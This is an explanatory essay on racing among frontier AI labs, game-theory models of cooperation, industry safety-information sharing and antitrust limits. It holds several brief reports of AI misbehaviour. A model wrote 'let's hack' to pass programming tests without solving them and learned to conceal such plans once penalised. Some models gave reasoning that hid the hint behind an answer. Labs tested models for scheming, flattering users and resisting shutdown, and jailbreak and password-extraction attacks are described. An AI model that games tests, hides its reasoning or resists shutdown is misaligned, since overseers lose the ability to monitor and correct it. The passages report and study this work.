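Even a safety warning can reveal how far ahead a lab is. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software, and restricted access to the model while it helped defenders fix them. Sam Altman of OpenAI called this "fear-based marketing". *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses the episode to introduce a model in which a warning makes a rival suspect it is falling behind, so the rival sometimes speeds up. In the model, the most advanced labs have the most to lose from this, so they keep quiet more often. Public records don't show whether Anthropic's warning changed OpenAI's plans, but OpenAI has said it began work on a famous mathematics problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

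In Ding's model, voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk if a lab's only reward for a warning is a lower risk of an accident that would also hurt the lab itself. Such a lab will speak up only when the warning does more good than harm. The model therefore doesn't imply that labs should stay silent, but paying them to report can prompt warnings that do more harm than good because they mostly spur rivals on.

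Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion to the race model. When firms can hide their internal models until release, pacing is harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The results differ because teams in the race model choose only once, so information only helps them judge which risks to take. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can see a rival speed up and respond, and the prospect of that response restrains them. Information is therefore most useful to labs that are already showing some restraint. Evidence of how careful a lab is should also be safer to share than evidence of how far ahead it is, though a lab may struggle to prove it is careful without revealing its lead.

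### Five conditions for cooperation

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, asked under what conditions companies would develop AI responsibly, expecting others to do the same. They defined cooperation as maintaining an acceptable level of safety, so cooperating companies can still compete on everything else. They identified five such conditions, each corresponding to a number in the two-lab game.

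| Condition | What it means for lab A | Number in the game |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | B will probably be careful | *p*, the chance that B is careful |
| Shared upside | Both gain a lot if both are careful | 3, which should be higher |
| Low exposure | A loses little if it is careful and B rushes | 1, which should be higher |
| Low advantage | A gains little by rushing alone | 4, which should be lower |
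| Shared downside | Both lose a lot if both rush | 2, which should be lower |

Trust alone can't lead to cooperation in the first game. Even if A is certain that B will be careful, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by being careful, so the payoffs have to change before trust can help.

Trust between the labs was limited in 2026. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all spoke in favour of a slower pace that September, so each had some reason to think the others were worried too. But such statements are easy to make, and rivals can't see one another's unreleased models. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence the same month. It commits them to safety audits, which could build trust, but it sets no penalties.

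When Anthropic helped fix the software flaws that its model had found, every company that used the software benefited modestly, including Anthropic's rivals. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) compares this kind of shared gain to that in aviation, where strict safety rules help airlines as a whole sell tickets.

If the labs' own warnings are right, they share an enormous risk, and other industries have cooperated over much smaller ones. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American nuclear operators set up and funded a body to inspect their plants, because another accident anywhere could have hurt them all. No AI accident has yet frightened the labs in the same way, and people find it easier to discount a danger that has only been predicted.

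Low advantage was the condition furthest from being met. Askell and colleagues expected close competition at the front to make cooperation harder, because a small burst of speed can then decide who leads. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies this for a scenario in which AI systems gradually take over AI research. Three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all moved at the speed that was best for the group, it would take 69 months and the chance would be 6%. The model measures danger by adding up the monthly rate of catastrophe over the whole period. A 75% chance corresponds to a total of about 1.39. A racing lab accepts another month's delay only if it lowers this total by at least 0.083, which at that level of danger cuts the chance of catastrophe by about two percentage points. Labs acting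 together would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.0025. Competition for commercial leadership accounts for 0.075 of the 0.083. Most of the rest arises because each lab ignores the danger it creates for its rivals.

The 75% and the 18 months come from another group's scenario and are not forecasts. Gan set the strength of competition to match labs racing that hard, so the calculation shows how strong the incentive to win would have to be to explain such a race. Surprisingly, it also implies that the race would end if every lab immediately published every capability finding, because no lab could get ahead. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and their publications also reach rivals abroad.

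Exposure was high for much the same reason. A lab that slowed down alone risked losing customers and falling behind. In Gan's model, its rivals respond by slowing down less than it did, so it gives up a lot for a small reduction in risk. Regulation can lower exposure. When the European Union required lead-free solder in electronics, a manufacturer had little to fear from a rival that kept using lead, because the rival could not sell those products there. Regulation and liability also help explain why drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety, despite strong incentives to hurry. The accord of September 2026 does much less to lower exposure, because it lets each lab choose its own speed.

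### The case for racing, and the reply

Some people accept that racing is dangerous and still favour it. They mostly mean a race between countries, above all the United States and China, though leaders of AI companies make the argument too. *Against racing to AGI* sets out their case before answering it. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. The case has four premises: AGI is possible soon, whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, it matters enormously who gets that control, and others are racing or soon will be. If all four are true, a democracy that holds back may hand lasting power to a dictatorship.

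Supporters add that AGI could cure diseases and make people richer, so it is better to have it early. They also point out that slowing capabilities would keep safety researchers waiting for the models they need to study. *Recursive self-improvement*, the loop in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable ones, could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. The race model of Armstrong and his co-authors also gives them some support, because in it a leader can be more cautious the further ahead it is. A careful developer might therefore race now to slow down later.

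The trouble with racing now to be careful later is that a real lab has to win its lead by speeding up, and its rivals can react. In the race model, leads are a matter of luck. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied such reactions by having 338 people play a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more but added to their own risk of a setback. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

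Players took the unsafe option about as often when the risk could reach 90% as when it could reach 60%, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. But an unsafe choice by the opponent nearly doubled the odds of an unsafe reply in the main analyses, and players who fell behind tended to take more risks. The researchers found these patterns only after the two effects they had planned to test did not appear, so the findings need to be replicated. Each player's risk also fell on that player alone, whereas a catastrophe would harm others too. Still, the behaviour fits the stag hunt, in which people rush because they expect others to.

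*Against racing to AGI* also argues that racing undermines the safety research meant to make the race safe. Much of that research consists of tests for whether a model is dangerous, which are useful only to a developer that can stop. Similarly, some methods of supervising models work only up to a certain level of capability, so a developer relying on them has to be able to stay below that level. Racing makes it harder for developers to stop or hold back when they most need to. It also leaves less time for safety work, so supporters of racing can't assume that faster capabilities research will bring enough safety research with it.

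Solving alignment would not make the winner safe either. Someone could use an obedient AGI to seize power, or a country that feared domination might start a war to prevent it. AI systems that track missiles and submarines could make nuclear powers afraid of losing their weapons to a surprise attack. People could also hand over more and more decisions to AI because their competitors were doing so, until nobody was really in charge. Preventing these things takes laws, treaties and public debate, which are harder to speed up than computing.

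The prize may also be smaller than it looks. AI that could defeat today's defences might not defeat a rival whose own AI was only a few months behind. Rivals can steal models, and in 2025 AI companies' security was generally around level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five means withstanding the most capable states. A country that feared defeat might also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between a frontrunner and a laggard, in which the case for racing depends on how much the winner gains, how uncertain the technology is and how likely a catastrophe is. If coming second is tolerable, self-interest can favour a moratorium.

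*Against racing to AGI* expresses its argument as changes to the payoffs in a two-player prisoner's dilemma. At first, each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both race, while a lone racer gets 4 and its rival gets 0. The dangers of racing lower the payoff when both race to 1, and doubts about the prize lower the lone racer's payoff to 3. The benefits of cooperation then raise the payoff for mutual restraint to 5, which makes the game a stag hunt. With these numbers, restraint has the higher expected payoff if the chance that the other side also holds back is more than one-third. The paper treats the numbers as illustrations, and the last change assumes much of what supporters of racing deny, because it counts benefits from cooperation that neither side can yet enforce.

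The hardest case is a rival that is certain to race whatever anyone else does. The paper takes no position on this case. Racing scores higher in its numbers, 1 to 0, but they leave out the possibility that human extinction is much worse than a rival's victory. The paper argues that such certainty is unrealistic, because racing makes a rival more likely to race and there are ways to discourage a rival from racing. These include an agreement that each side can check and the threat of sabotage, which could gain time but might lead to war. As evidence that countries were not yet racing in 2025, the paper notes that governments were spending little on the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were free to download. This is little evidence about companies, which were plainly competing already.

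The case against racing is therefore strong while a rival is still deciding whether to race, and weaker once the rival has decided. Labs seem at least partly undecided, since their leaders have publicly asked for a way to slow down together. Supporters of racing are right that one side's restraint achieves little on its own, but that is a reason to seek an agreement as well as a reason to race.

### Where real labs differ from the models

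Several of the models' assumptions make the problem look worse than it is. In the race model, caution always slows development, but feedback training made chatbots both safer and easier to sell, so the conflict is mainly over safety work that customers never notice. The race model also has a single finish line, whereas a company that comes second in AI can often copy the leader and learn from its mistakes. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that being first may bring little advantage, in which case companies have less reason to cut corners. To examine a bad case, they also assumed that companies care only about profit. They didn't believe this, and warned that treating companies this way can help make it true. Many people at the labs care about safety for its own sake, and they can object or leave.

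Other assumptions make the problem look easier. In the race model only the winner can cause a disaster, but several labs now run very capable models, and any of them could cause one. A lab can also be careless by mistake, if it misjudges what its model can do. Its rivals may not be able to tell this from cheating, especially if nobody has defined what counts as careful.

Most importantly, the simple games assume both labs agree about the danger. Suppose lab A thinks rushing would reduce each lab's payoff by 2, and lab B thinks it would reduce it by only 0.5. A is in a stag hunt and would be careful if it trusted B, but B is still in a prisoner's dilemma and will rush whatever A does. If A knows this, it will rush too. One sceptical lab can therefore lead every lab to rush, and promises of good faith will not help, because B is already acting in good faith. Better evidence about the risk might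 help, and so might a rule that binds B whatever it believes.

Even full cooperation between labs might not produce the right amount of safety. The common speed in Gan's model is best for the labs, but it doesn't account for the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh's firms likewise count only their own profits. When the risk is low enough, both firms do better by racing than by pacing, even with the chance of disaster included. The labs would then have no dilemma to solve, but the public might still have good reason to want them to slow down.

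## How do rival labs work together on safety in practice?

The leading American labs cooperate on safety mostly by warning one another about attacks on their models. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models, and researchers from rival labs have written joint recommendations. All of this is voluntary, and it rarely involves unreleased models, which matter most to competition.

### What the Frontier Model Forum does

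Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 all six companies signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The Forum described the agreement in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

| What members may share | Examples |
|---|---|
| Weaknesses in models | Jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), poisoned training data |
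| Threats to models | Who is trying to steal or manipulate a model, and how |
| Capabilities of concern | Signs that a model could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or act on its own |

Suppose researchers at Anthropic find that a very long prompt can get past a model's safeguards. Through the Forum, they can tell researchers at Google, who can try the same prompt on their own model and fix any weakness before criminals find it. The Forum had arranged a few exchanges like this before the agreement, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse of its models.

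Members may use the information they receive only for safety and security. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the permitted uses, which include improving safeguards, testing models and planning for emergencies. For instance, a lab could turn a jailbreak reported by a rival into training examples that teach its own model to refuse. The rule is harder to apply to information about capabilities of concern. If a lab hears that a rival's model can carry out a cyberattack without human help, it also learns that such a model is possible, and its staff can't forget this when they plan their next training run.

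By February 2026, members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security flaws and safety protocols, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, questions that either a legitimate biologist or a would-be attacker might ask. It says the first year led to concrete safety improvements at member firms, but its updates don't describe any specific fixes or give figures. Some secrecy is sensible, since a published jailbreak helps attackers, but a count of the flaws members reported and fixed would reveal little. Without one, outsiders can't check the Forum's claim.

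The Forum wants to keep this sharing separate from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies the authorities after something has gone wrong, usually because the law requires it. It argues, probably correctly, that companies will share less if telling a rival about a problem also obliges them to tell a regulator. The separation also suits the companies that support the Forum, because they can discuss near misses without the public finding out.

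*Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, which the Forum released in 2026, describes a common method for rating jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks. A rating combines how much ability the jailbreak unlocks, how many kinds of task it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that anyone can copy from a web page to produce working attack software should rate far above one that takes an expert a week and yields textbook material. Without a common scale, two labs might rank the same flaw differently and fix less dangerous flaws first. The Forum has not yet shown that different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings.

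The Forum still had only six members in June 2026, when its director testified to the US Congress (Meserole, 2026). Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer was a member. The Forum had said in February that it planned to try sharing with other frontier companies.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the last two of which are reasoning models, meaning that they work through a problem in writing before they answer. Both companies relaxed some of the outer safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI (2025) published these results for Claude beside those for its own models:

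| Subject | What OpenAI tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction hierarchy | Whether a model keeps to its standing instructions when a user tries to override them | The Claude models did best on conflicts of this kind, slightly ahead of o3 |
| Jailbreaks | Whether trained-in safeguards hold | o3 and o4-mini generally held up better than Claude |
| Hallucination | Whether a model makes up facts when it can't look them up | Claude refused up to 70% of the questions; o3 and o4-mini refused fewer but made up more |
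| Scheming | Whether a model deceives people in staged situations | o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates |

In one test of the instruction hierarchy, OpenAI put a password in a model's instructions and tried to extract it with a series of prompts. The two Claude models and o3 protected it every time. On a harder version, Opus 4 once identified the trick in its written reasoning but revealed the password anyway.

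Anthropic's tests put OpenAI's models in simulated situations that might lead them to flatter users, help with crimes or resist being shut down. Anthropic reported that o3 behaved at least as well overall as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with misuse. Nearly all the models from both companies flattered users to some degree.

The scores are a poor guide to which company's models were safer. In one test, OpenAI gave Claude prompts that people had found by attacking particular OpenAI models. This probably favoured Claude, because the prompts were aimed at another model's weaknesses. Automatic grading also made mistakes, and after OpenAI allowed for them, Claude did about as well as o3 in one jailbreak scenario.

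The exercise was more useful for finding blind spots. Some of Anthropic's tests covered subjects that OpenAI did not usually test, such as whistleblowing, where a model reports its user's wrongdoing to someone else. But the companies tested only models already in public use, so any dangerous flaw they found would already have reached users. By the time the results appeared in August, OpenAI had launched GPT-5, which was not part of the exercise.

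Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in an interview that it is increasingly important for labs to test the safety of each other's models (Zeff, 2025, *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*). TechBriefly reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had violated terms that forbid using Claude to improve competing products. Zaremba said the dispute was unrelated to the safety tests, but the access that lets a rival's safety team test a model can also let its engineers study the product.

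The two companies discussed a more formal arrangement in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. A summary by the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) says the agreement would have been legally binding and would have covered models already on sale but not unreleased ones, and that neither company would have kept the other's data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the companies dropped the deal after it reached the contract stage, but the Wallstreetcn summary describes the talks as ongoing.

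That September, OpenAI also said it was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the work had been under way for several weeks (Deccan Chronicle, report of the same title, 2026). The companies do not seem to have published a joint test from this work by early December.

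### A joint warning about readable reasoning

A model's written reasoning, called its chain of thought, can show developers what the model is about to do. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that wrote "let's hack" while finding ways to pass programming tests without solving the problems. When its developer trained it to avoid such plans, it learned to hide them.

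In July 2025 about 40 researchers published a joint paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues). They included Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, along with people from Meta, independent evaluators and the British government's testing body. They argued that today's models have to write out their reasoning to solve hard enough problems, because the text serves as their working memory. A monitor that reads the text can therefore catch some bad plans before the model acts on them.

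The authors warned that developers could easily lose this advantage. If training rewards only correct answers, a model's written reasoning may drift into a shorthand that people can't follow. If training punishes bad thoughts, models may learn to conceal them. Models with new designs might reason in numbers instead of words. The authors asked labs to measure how well people can monitor their models' reasoning, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. OpenAI released a set of such measurements that December.

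Readable reasoning is an imperfect safeguard. Song and colleagues cite models that gave a logical argument for an answer they had taken from a hint. Following the recommendation could also put a lab at a greater disadvantage than sharing a jailbreak does. A design that reasons in numbers might be cheaper or more capable, and a lab that rejected it would fall behind unless its rivals rejected it too. The paper binds none of the companies, so whether they follow the recommendation will only become clear when one of them finds an unreadable design that works better.

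### Why share safety work and guard capabilities?

Labs have a commercial reason to share safety work that doesn't apply to capabilities. If one chatbot fails to fix a spreadsheet and another succeeds, the customer can see the difference and switch. Serious safety failures are rare, so a company will struggle to prove that its model is less likely to cause one. If a rival's model blackmails a customer, other customers may lose trust in AI generally, and every lab would lose business.

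Suppose there are four labs, and each one that adopts a safety fix prevents $8 million in expected damage that would have fallen equally on all four. A lab that uses the fix alone saves itself $2 million. If it gives the fix to the other three and they use it too, it saves $8 million, so it has good reason to share. But if the fix costs $10 million to develop, no lab will pay for it alone, even though the four together would save $32 million. We should therefore expect labs to share the safety findings they have and to spend too little on producing new ones.

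This explanation fits the Forum's jailbreak sharing well, but other cases contradict it. Customers can see some safety differences. They notice when a model refuses a harmless question, so a lab that learns to block dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones has a better product and a reason to keep the method to itself. OpenAI also mentioned in its report on the cross-testing that GPT-5 had improved on flattery, hallucination and misuse, which is useful publicity as well as safety information.

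Companies sometimes share advances in capabilities, too. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek have released powerful models for anyone to download. A company that trails the leader may gain more from having many people build on its model than from keeping it secret.

Labs also cooperate to protect their capabilities. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Frontier Model Forum to detect Chinese competitors that copied their models, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The copying method, distillation, trains one model on the answers of another. Stopping it could help safety, since Song and colleagues note that attackers can use a copy to work out attacks on the original. But the companies also have an interest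 in keeping cheaper copies off the market.

The same mixture of motives appears in the debate over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues that they are harder to keep safe because the developer can't withdraw access or update the safeguards after release. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, reply that stricter scrutiny could entrench the largest companies, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported. Amodei is right about the loss of control, but closed labs would also benefit from the rules, as the critics say. A position shared by rival labs therefore needs to be judged on its evidence, even when the people who hold it are sincere.

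These cases suggest that labs share whatever protects them all, including whatever protects their lead over outsiders, and withhold whatever could help them win customers from one another. Much, but not all, safety work falls in the first group.

### The antitrust obstacle

Labs that want to cooperate also have to consider antitrust law, which is meant to stop competitors from agreeing to compete less. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) explains how this ban might apply to cooperation on safety.

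A court would first ask whether the labs had made an agreement. A lab that delays a model entirely on its own initiative has not made one. If there is an agreement, its type determines which test the court applies. Agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output are usually illegal *per se*, which means that the court condemns them without considering their benefits. Courts judge most other agreements by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

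Joint testing is fairly easy to defend under these rules. If two labs test each other's chatbots, both can still choose their own products, release dates and prices, and customers may get better products. The main danger is that testers learn a rival's release dates or commercial plans, which could help the companies coordinate instead of compete. Testers are more likely to learn these things if they have access to unreleased models.

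An agreed delay is much riskier under antitrust law. If two labs promise not to release a new model before March, customers have fewer products to choose from in the meantime, just as they would if the labs were trying to keep prices up. A good motive may not protect the labs. When an engineers' society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety, the US Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978 because the rule of reason doesn't allow a defence that competition itself is harmful.

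In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed that labs pause work on similar models whenever one model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Felstead assessed four versions of the idea:

| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each lab decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Labs sign a contract to pause when any of their models fails | High, because they agree to limit output |
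| Shared auditor | Each lab signs separately with the same auditor and pauses when any lab's model fails | Uncertain, though independent and objective tests would help |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulator orders the pause | None |

Labs would defend a shared auditor by citing cases where competitors can't offer a product without some agreement. Football teams must agree on the size of the field, for example, so courts apply the rule of reason to their league's rules. The comparison seems weak for AI, because labs already sell models without any agreement to pause. They would have to argue that safe models are a different product, which no single lab can supply while its rivals race.

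OpenAI's charter raises a similar problem. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the other project would presumably have to accept its help, and that could turn a one-sided decision into an agreement to restrict output.

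Felstead thinks most safety cooperation would survive a legal challenge, but he worries that companies may avoid cooperating anyway because a case is expensive and the rules are unclear. States and private parties can sue, as well as the federal government, and a private party that wins can normally collect three times its losses. Anthropic asked for official guidance on the question in 2024.

Among other remedies, Felstead (2026) suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that Congress could extend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which already protects joint research. Under the act, courts judge qualifying projects by the rule of reason, and damages can be limited to the actual loss. Joint testing might already qualify, but the act excludes agreements that restrict output, so Felstead suggests an exception for pauses that respond to a specific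 danger, last a limited time and are open to review.

Congress could also copy the exemption it created in 2015 for companies that share information about cyberattacks. The Law Reform Institute has drafted such a bill, which would protect the exchange of "information or assistance" to reduce risks from frontier models. The bill would reduce the Forum's legal risk, but its wording does not obviously cover a pause.

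Regulators could act faster than Congress. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which they had issued in 2000. Felstead wants the agencies to write new guidelines that explicitly protect safety research. The old ones had a safe zone for companies with a combined market share of 20% or less, which would be of little use to the leading labs. A lab could also ask the Justice Department for its view of a particular plan. Neither new guidelines nor a favorable view from the department would stop a private party from suing.

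These remedies would help most with an agreed pause, where the legal risk is real, and probably less with joint testing. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain why the 2025 exercise covered only released models, but a lab has strong commercial reasons to hide an unreleased model from its closest rival whatever the law permits. A broad exemption would also be risky in such a concentrated industry, because labs allowed to discuss delays for safety could use the same meetings to protect their profits. Felstead's conditions for a pause, particularly outside review, are therefore essential.

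### Cooperation across borders

The Singapore Consensus is a list of research priorities from a conference that more than 100 people from 11 countries attended on 26 April 2025. A committee wrote a draft, and participants revised it over several rounds. The committee included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, and two members from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Lan Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang. The contributors spoke for themselves rather than their employers, which included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, Chinese institutions such as the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and several governments' AI safety institutes.

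The document covers ways to assess the risks of AI systems, build them safely and control them after release. It marks some topics as "areas of mutual interest", meaning that developers would benefit from sharing the results even with competitors. The comparison is with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but share information about safety. Song and colleagues give four main examples:

- **Risk thresholds.** Developers could agree on which test results call for action, such as a model's ability to give substantial help with cyberattacks.
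- **Some tests for dangerous capabilities.** A country that finds that a new system could help criminals worldwide may want to warn others. Methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities are too sensitive to share so freely.
- **Records of serious incidents.** Developers could collect and exchange these as aircraft makers do after accidents.
- **Reviews of risk management.** Developers could compare which safety procedures worked and which failed.

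These choices broadly match what Bucknall and colleagues thought rivals could safely share, but the Singapore document draws on their paper, so the match is not independent support.

The Singapore conference produced a research agenda but no commitment to exchange anything. Its list of contributors names nobody from DeepSeek or Alibaba, two of the main Chinese developers, so the Chinese side consisted largely of academics and public institutes. A year later, three of the American companies that had sent people to the conference were sharing information to stop Chinese competitors from copying their models. A joint record of accidents is still possible, but the companies that would have to contribute to it have not yet agreed to one.

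## Should safety researchers cooperate with the labs or oppose them?

Safety researchers can help the labs build AI more carefully or try to stop them from building it. Most have chosen to help, by working at the labs, testing their models or at least staying on good terms with them. In a 2022 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked whether this made sense, and others have been responding to it since.

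Alexander imagined a world in which Exxon and Shell did "fossil fuel capabilities", Greenpeace and the Sierra Club did "fossil fuel safety", and everyone went to the same parties. An activist like Greta Thunberg might leave protesting for the coal business. AI seemed to him to work this way. Many safety researchers believed that AI could end the world and that the best hope was to delay it, yet they got excited about the projects of friends who were speeding it up. Readers of his posts on AI safety asked about this more than anything else. The opposition he had in mind was mild and excluded anything violent or illegal. Safety researchers could disapprove of capabilities jobs and lobby for rules that would hobble the industry, as American regulation had hobbled nuclear power.

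### Why Alexander wanted to keep the alliance

Alexander still decided the alliance was worth keeping, and called the argument for breaking it "pretty slim". His main worry was that shaming would work only on people who could feel shame, which in 2022 meant those at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If these labs slowed down, the lead would pass to companies such as Facebook and Salesforce, which he thought cared less about safety. He asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048.

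He made these dates up, and admitted that if the real choice was between 2030 and 2060, thirty more years of alignment research might be worth having. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much the extra time reduces the risk. Suppose a careful developer has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careless one working at the same time has a 20% chance. A four-year delay that hands the lead to the careless developer is worthwhile only if the extra research cuts that developer's risk by more than half.

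Alexander's other reasons were practical. The companies paid for good safety teams and gave them the latest models, and they might stop if safety researchers became their enemies. Safety research also needed recruits, most of whom would be students and academics who liked AI research. If the movement attacked that research, these people might come to see the movement the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Finally, friendly companies might agree to useful policies. One group was trying to get them to accept a common policy on publishing dangerous results, and the companies were at least listening. Alexander was even willing, with some distaste, to accept rules that let only three big companies work on human-level AI, provided the rules made them go slowly.

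### What has changed since 2022

Several of these premises no longer hold. In 2022 a campaign to slow AI down would have been an attack on the labs, but in June 2026 Anthropic itself called for an "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" (Center for AI Safety, *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*). That September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry must improve its models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. Safety advocates can now ask for a slowdown without contradicting the labs' public position. It is less clear whether the labs will act on that position. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin warned that the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

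Governments have also become more willing to act. Alexander expected a political constituency for slowing AI to grow only once things got "really crazy". In June 2026, the US government restricted Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, within days of its release. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that a political action committee that backs regulation of AI and data centres won all six races in which it spent money in the November midterms. It also cites a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though more voters named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living. Governments' greater willingness to act weakens Alexander's main argument, because a law binds companies whether or not they feel shame.

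The companies also need the safety movement less than they used to. In 2022 Anthropic raised most of its money from people close to the movement. When it went public in November 2026, it raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Its new shareholders may not welcome a slowdown, and the movement's goodwill now matters much less to the company, except perhaps in hiring.

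The fear of losing recruits also looks less justified now that more than half of AI researchers in one survey support slowing or stopping frontier development. But the strongest models are still inside the labs, and American law still does not bind China. Alexander thought an agreement with China would be very hard to reach, and it hasn't become obviously easier.

### The case for slowing AI down

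Later in 2022, Katja Grace, who leads the survey of AI researchers, replied to Alexander and others who dismissed the idea of slowing AI. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), she argued that the safety community was applying a double standard. People who thought they might manage something as ambitious as designing a safe superintelligence gave up on slowing AI because it meant coordinating a lot of people. She didn't claim to know that slowing AI was right, but she thought the first guess should be "probably" and that people should think hard before giving up on it.

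By slowing down, she meant any of three things: reducing the overall speed of progress, moving effort from more dangerous to less dangerous work, or halting some kinds of work until researchers are confident the work is safe. None of these requires a world government. Funders can move their money, labs can publish less, and researchers can agree in advance on when to stop an experiment.

Grace argues from history that people often leave valuable technologies alone. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. Countries barely pursue human cloning or the genetic modification of babies, though nobody made them sign an agreement, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited babies' genes. Progress can be slow even without opposition. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria,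 but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. These cases show that economic pressure is weaker than people often assume. But none of them involved companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars to be first, so they are better evidence that restraint is possible than that it is likely.

She also questioned whether AI development is an arms race. In her simplest game, two sides decide whether to build a weapon. A side that builds loses 1, and if it builds alone, it takes 10 from the other. She then added the possibility that either side's weapon causes a disaster in which both sides lose 10. The table gives the average payoff to one side.

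| You | Rival | No risk | 50% risk | Certain disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Builds | −1 | −6 | −11 |
| Build | Doesn't | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| Don't | Builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Don't | Doesn't | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If there is no risk, building is the best choice whatever your rival does, and if disaster is certain, it never is. At a 50% risk, the best choice is to do whatever your rival does, as in the stag hunt. With these payoffs, the situation remains an ordinary arms race until the risk reaches 45%, far above what most AI researchers expect. But Grace's numbers are only illustrations, and a loss of 10 is very small for human extinction. If a disaster counts as a loss of 100, building alone stops being worthwhile at a risk of about 8%. That is within the range of AI researchers' median estimates, so two people who accept the same estimate can disagree about racing because one thinks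 extinction is much worse than losing the race.

### Would a delay make things worse?

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that slowing AI would create an *overhang*, a stock of unused computing power and better methods that builds up during the delay. If the computing power available for one training run doubles every year, the first model after a three-year pause could use eight times as much as the last one before it. Developers would skip the intermediate models from which they might have learned what goes wrong, and a system trying to take over would have far more hardware to run on.

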